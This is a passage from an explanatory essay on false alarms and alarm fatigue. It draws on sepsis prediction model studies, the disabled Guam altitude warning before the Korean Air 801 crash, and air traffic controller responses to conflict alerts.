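If the first alarm leads a nurse to examine the patient and the patient is put on a watch list, the next 30 alarms add little, so it makes no sense to count 30 misses when the model does not raise them. Scoring each prediction separately also gives more weight to long stays, just as scoring each second gives more weight to long seizures.

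Per-prediction results also depend heavily on the prediction window. At OHSU, precision was 2% when predicting over the next four hours and 26% over the rest of the stay. The four-hour figure is the relevant one for an alarm that calls a doctor to the bedside at once, while the rest-of-stay figure is more relevant for a list of patients whom a team reviews each morning. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither method is right for every purpose.

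Counting the patients staff would have to assess each day avoids some of this difficulty. The Tufts data cover 77 days. The published rates imply that the model flagged about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, and that eight or nine of them developed sepsis within eight hours of a high score. The hospitals can judge whether they have enough nurses to assess that many patients. They would also need to know how many alarms sound after muting, because those interrupt staff.

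Neither study measured *alarm fatigue*, the tendency of staff to ignore alarms after many false ones. Tuttle and colleagues think that 24 false alarms for each real one would probably be unsustainable. This is a reasonable guess, but the Tufts trial could not test it because the model ran silently, without showing its alarms to staff.

### The warning that Guam switched off

Aviation has longer experience of how people respond to alarms. Its warnings for air traffic controllers follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, unlike Epic's model, which was trained on data. The warnings' error rates are therefore poor evidence about learned classifiers, but the controllers' responses are still relevant.

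On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles short of Guam's airport, and 228 of the 254 people aboard died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had equipped Guam's radar with a minimum safe altitude warning, a program that alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low for the terrain or soon will be. The program gave no warning about flight 801 because the FAA had deliberately disabled it across almost all of the radar's coverage area.

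The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) recounts that Guam's minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers received so many nuisance alarms that the FAA installed software that blocked every alert within 54 miles. This left a ring one mile wide, about 4% of the original area and far from the airport. The staff involved reportedly meant the block to be temporary, but no record of their agreement exists, according to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). The block took effect in February 1995 and was still in place two and a half years later.

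The FAA missed two chances to restore the warning. Inspectors noted the change in July 1995 as information that required no action, and they did not mention it in their April 1997 report. A disabled alarm is easy to overlook because a working one is also silent when there is no danger. After the crash, the FAA checked its other sites, and test flights revealed another blocked area, in South Carolina, that nobody had known about.

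In a simulation with the original settings, the warning sounded 64 seconds before impact. A controller would have had to relay it to the airport tower, which would then have had to alert the crew. The NTSB concluded that there was enough time to do this and for the crew to avoid the hill. It named the captain's poorly executed approach and the crew's failure to monitor it as the probable cause, and the disabled warning as a contributing factor.

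It is less certain that the crew would have acted on a call from the tower. Nine seconds before impact, an alarm in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was descending too fast, and the first officer said "sink rate okay". A call a minute earlier might have had more effect, because it would have come from a person and given the crew more time to think.

The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, switching it off had spared controllers roughly 16,000 nuisance alarms in two and a half years, but it had also removed one warning that might have saved 228 lives, an exchange few people would accept. The case shows that nuisance alarms can lead people to disable a warning, which reduces recall to almost zero even though the underlying rule detects danger as well as before. But Guam is well known because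 it ended in disaster, so it is not evidence of how often a disabled alarm leads to an accident.

### Do false alarms make controllers ignore real ones?

The Guam staff disabled a whole system. Controllers who keep their alarms on might instead become slower to respond to them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this "cry wolf" effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close. The alerts came from five control centres, and 47% were false.

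Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the same aircraft on their screens, so they did not depend on the alert to learn of the danger and could check an alert quickly. The crew of the fishing vessel that switched off its flood alarm could not see the water coming in.

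This is good evidence that false alarms don't necessarily make people ignore real ones, but a comparison of five centres could easily miss a moderate effect. The alerts were also right 53% of the time, far more often than the sepsis model's. Controllers might respond differently if only one alert in 25 were real.

In a laboratory experiment, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots perform a task like flying while an alarm helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alarm gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less and their flying improved. They may have been right to comply less, if most of the alerts were not worth the interruption.

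An FAA report, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), suggests that controllers make the same judgement. It examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 facilities.

| Alerts with no response from the controller | En-route centres | Approach and tower facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 62% | 44% |
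| Low-altitude warnings | 91% | 61% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. When controllers did act, they had done so before the alert about two-thirds of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts and 87% to 97% of low-altitude warnings were unnecessary. These shares are much higher than the 47% in the other field study, partly because they include correct alerts that gave controllers no new information.

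The absence of errors is reassuring, but the sample is small. The percentages imply at least 375 unanswered alerts, so by the rule of three, up to about one in 125 such alerts could still lead to an error. Allendoerfer and colleagues also warn that so many useless alerts may weaken responses to genuine ones. They recommend a mute that works like a snooze button, so that the alert returns if further criteria are met. Similarly, a hospital could let a muted sepsis alarm sound again if the patient's score rose well above its level at the first alarm.

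Some air traffic controllers ignore alerts when precision is very low. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months and found that 313 were false. In most of the false alerts, the system had mistaken two radar tracks of one aircraft for two aircraft. Of 26 controllers surveyed, seven said they simply suppressed the alerts, and the other 19 said they examined each one before acknowledging it.

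No incident followed. But only two of the alerts were genuine, so the study cannot show what happens when a controller who habitually suppresses alerts gets a real one. Controllers there also had other, more accurate warnings, so suppressing alerts may be dangerous only if those warnings fail.

### What the records leave out

Like a hard-landing monitor, a live sepsis alarm changes the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without it. If prompt treatment prevents five of those cases, the alarm's precision appears to be 15%. If the alarm instead leads staff to order cultures and antibiotics for five other sick patients among the 100, who then meet the definition of sepsis, its precision appears to be 25%. Both effects can occur at once, and researchers cannot separate them from the records alone.

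Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give two reasons to think it was small. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 arrived, and all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1. These reasons make a sudden distortion less likely but do not rule out one that began with version 1 and continued. The silent run at Tufts avoids the problem, at least for alerts from version 2.

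Missed cases are harder to identify. The definition of sepsis in both studies requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as healthy. If a tenth of septic patients went unrecognised and the model missed them too, a reported recall of 60% would correspond to a true recall of 54%. Nobody knows how many such patients there are, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. Estimating the number would require reviewing a large random sample of records from unflagged, untreated patients, and the programming agent's monitor would need a similar review.

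Even complete records would not show whether an alarm saves lives. Azamfirei and colleagues describe a study of another sepsis alarm, TREWS, in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff had confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. Prompt treatment may explain this, but an overstretched ward may both confirm alerts late and lose more patients for other reasons. A trial could remove that explanation by showing the alarms for some randomly chosen patients and hiding them for others, but staff might learn from the visible alarms and treat the other patients differently too. Randomly assigning whole hospitals would limit this problem, but detecting a difference of three points would require many hospitals.
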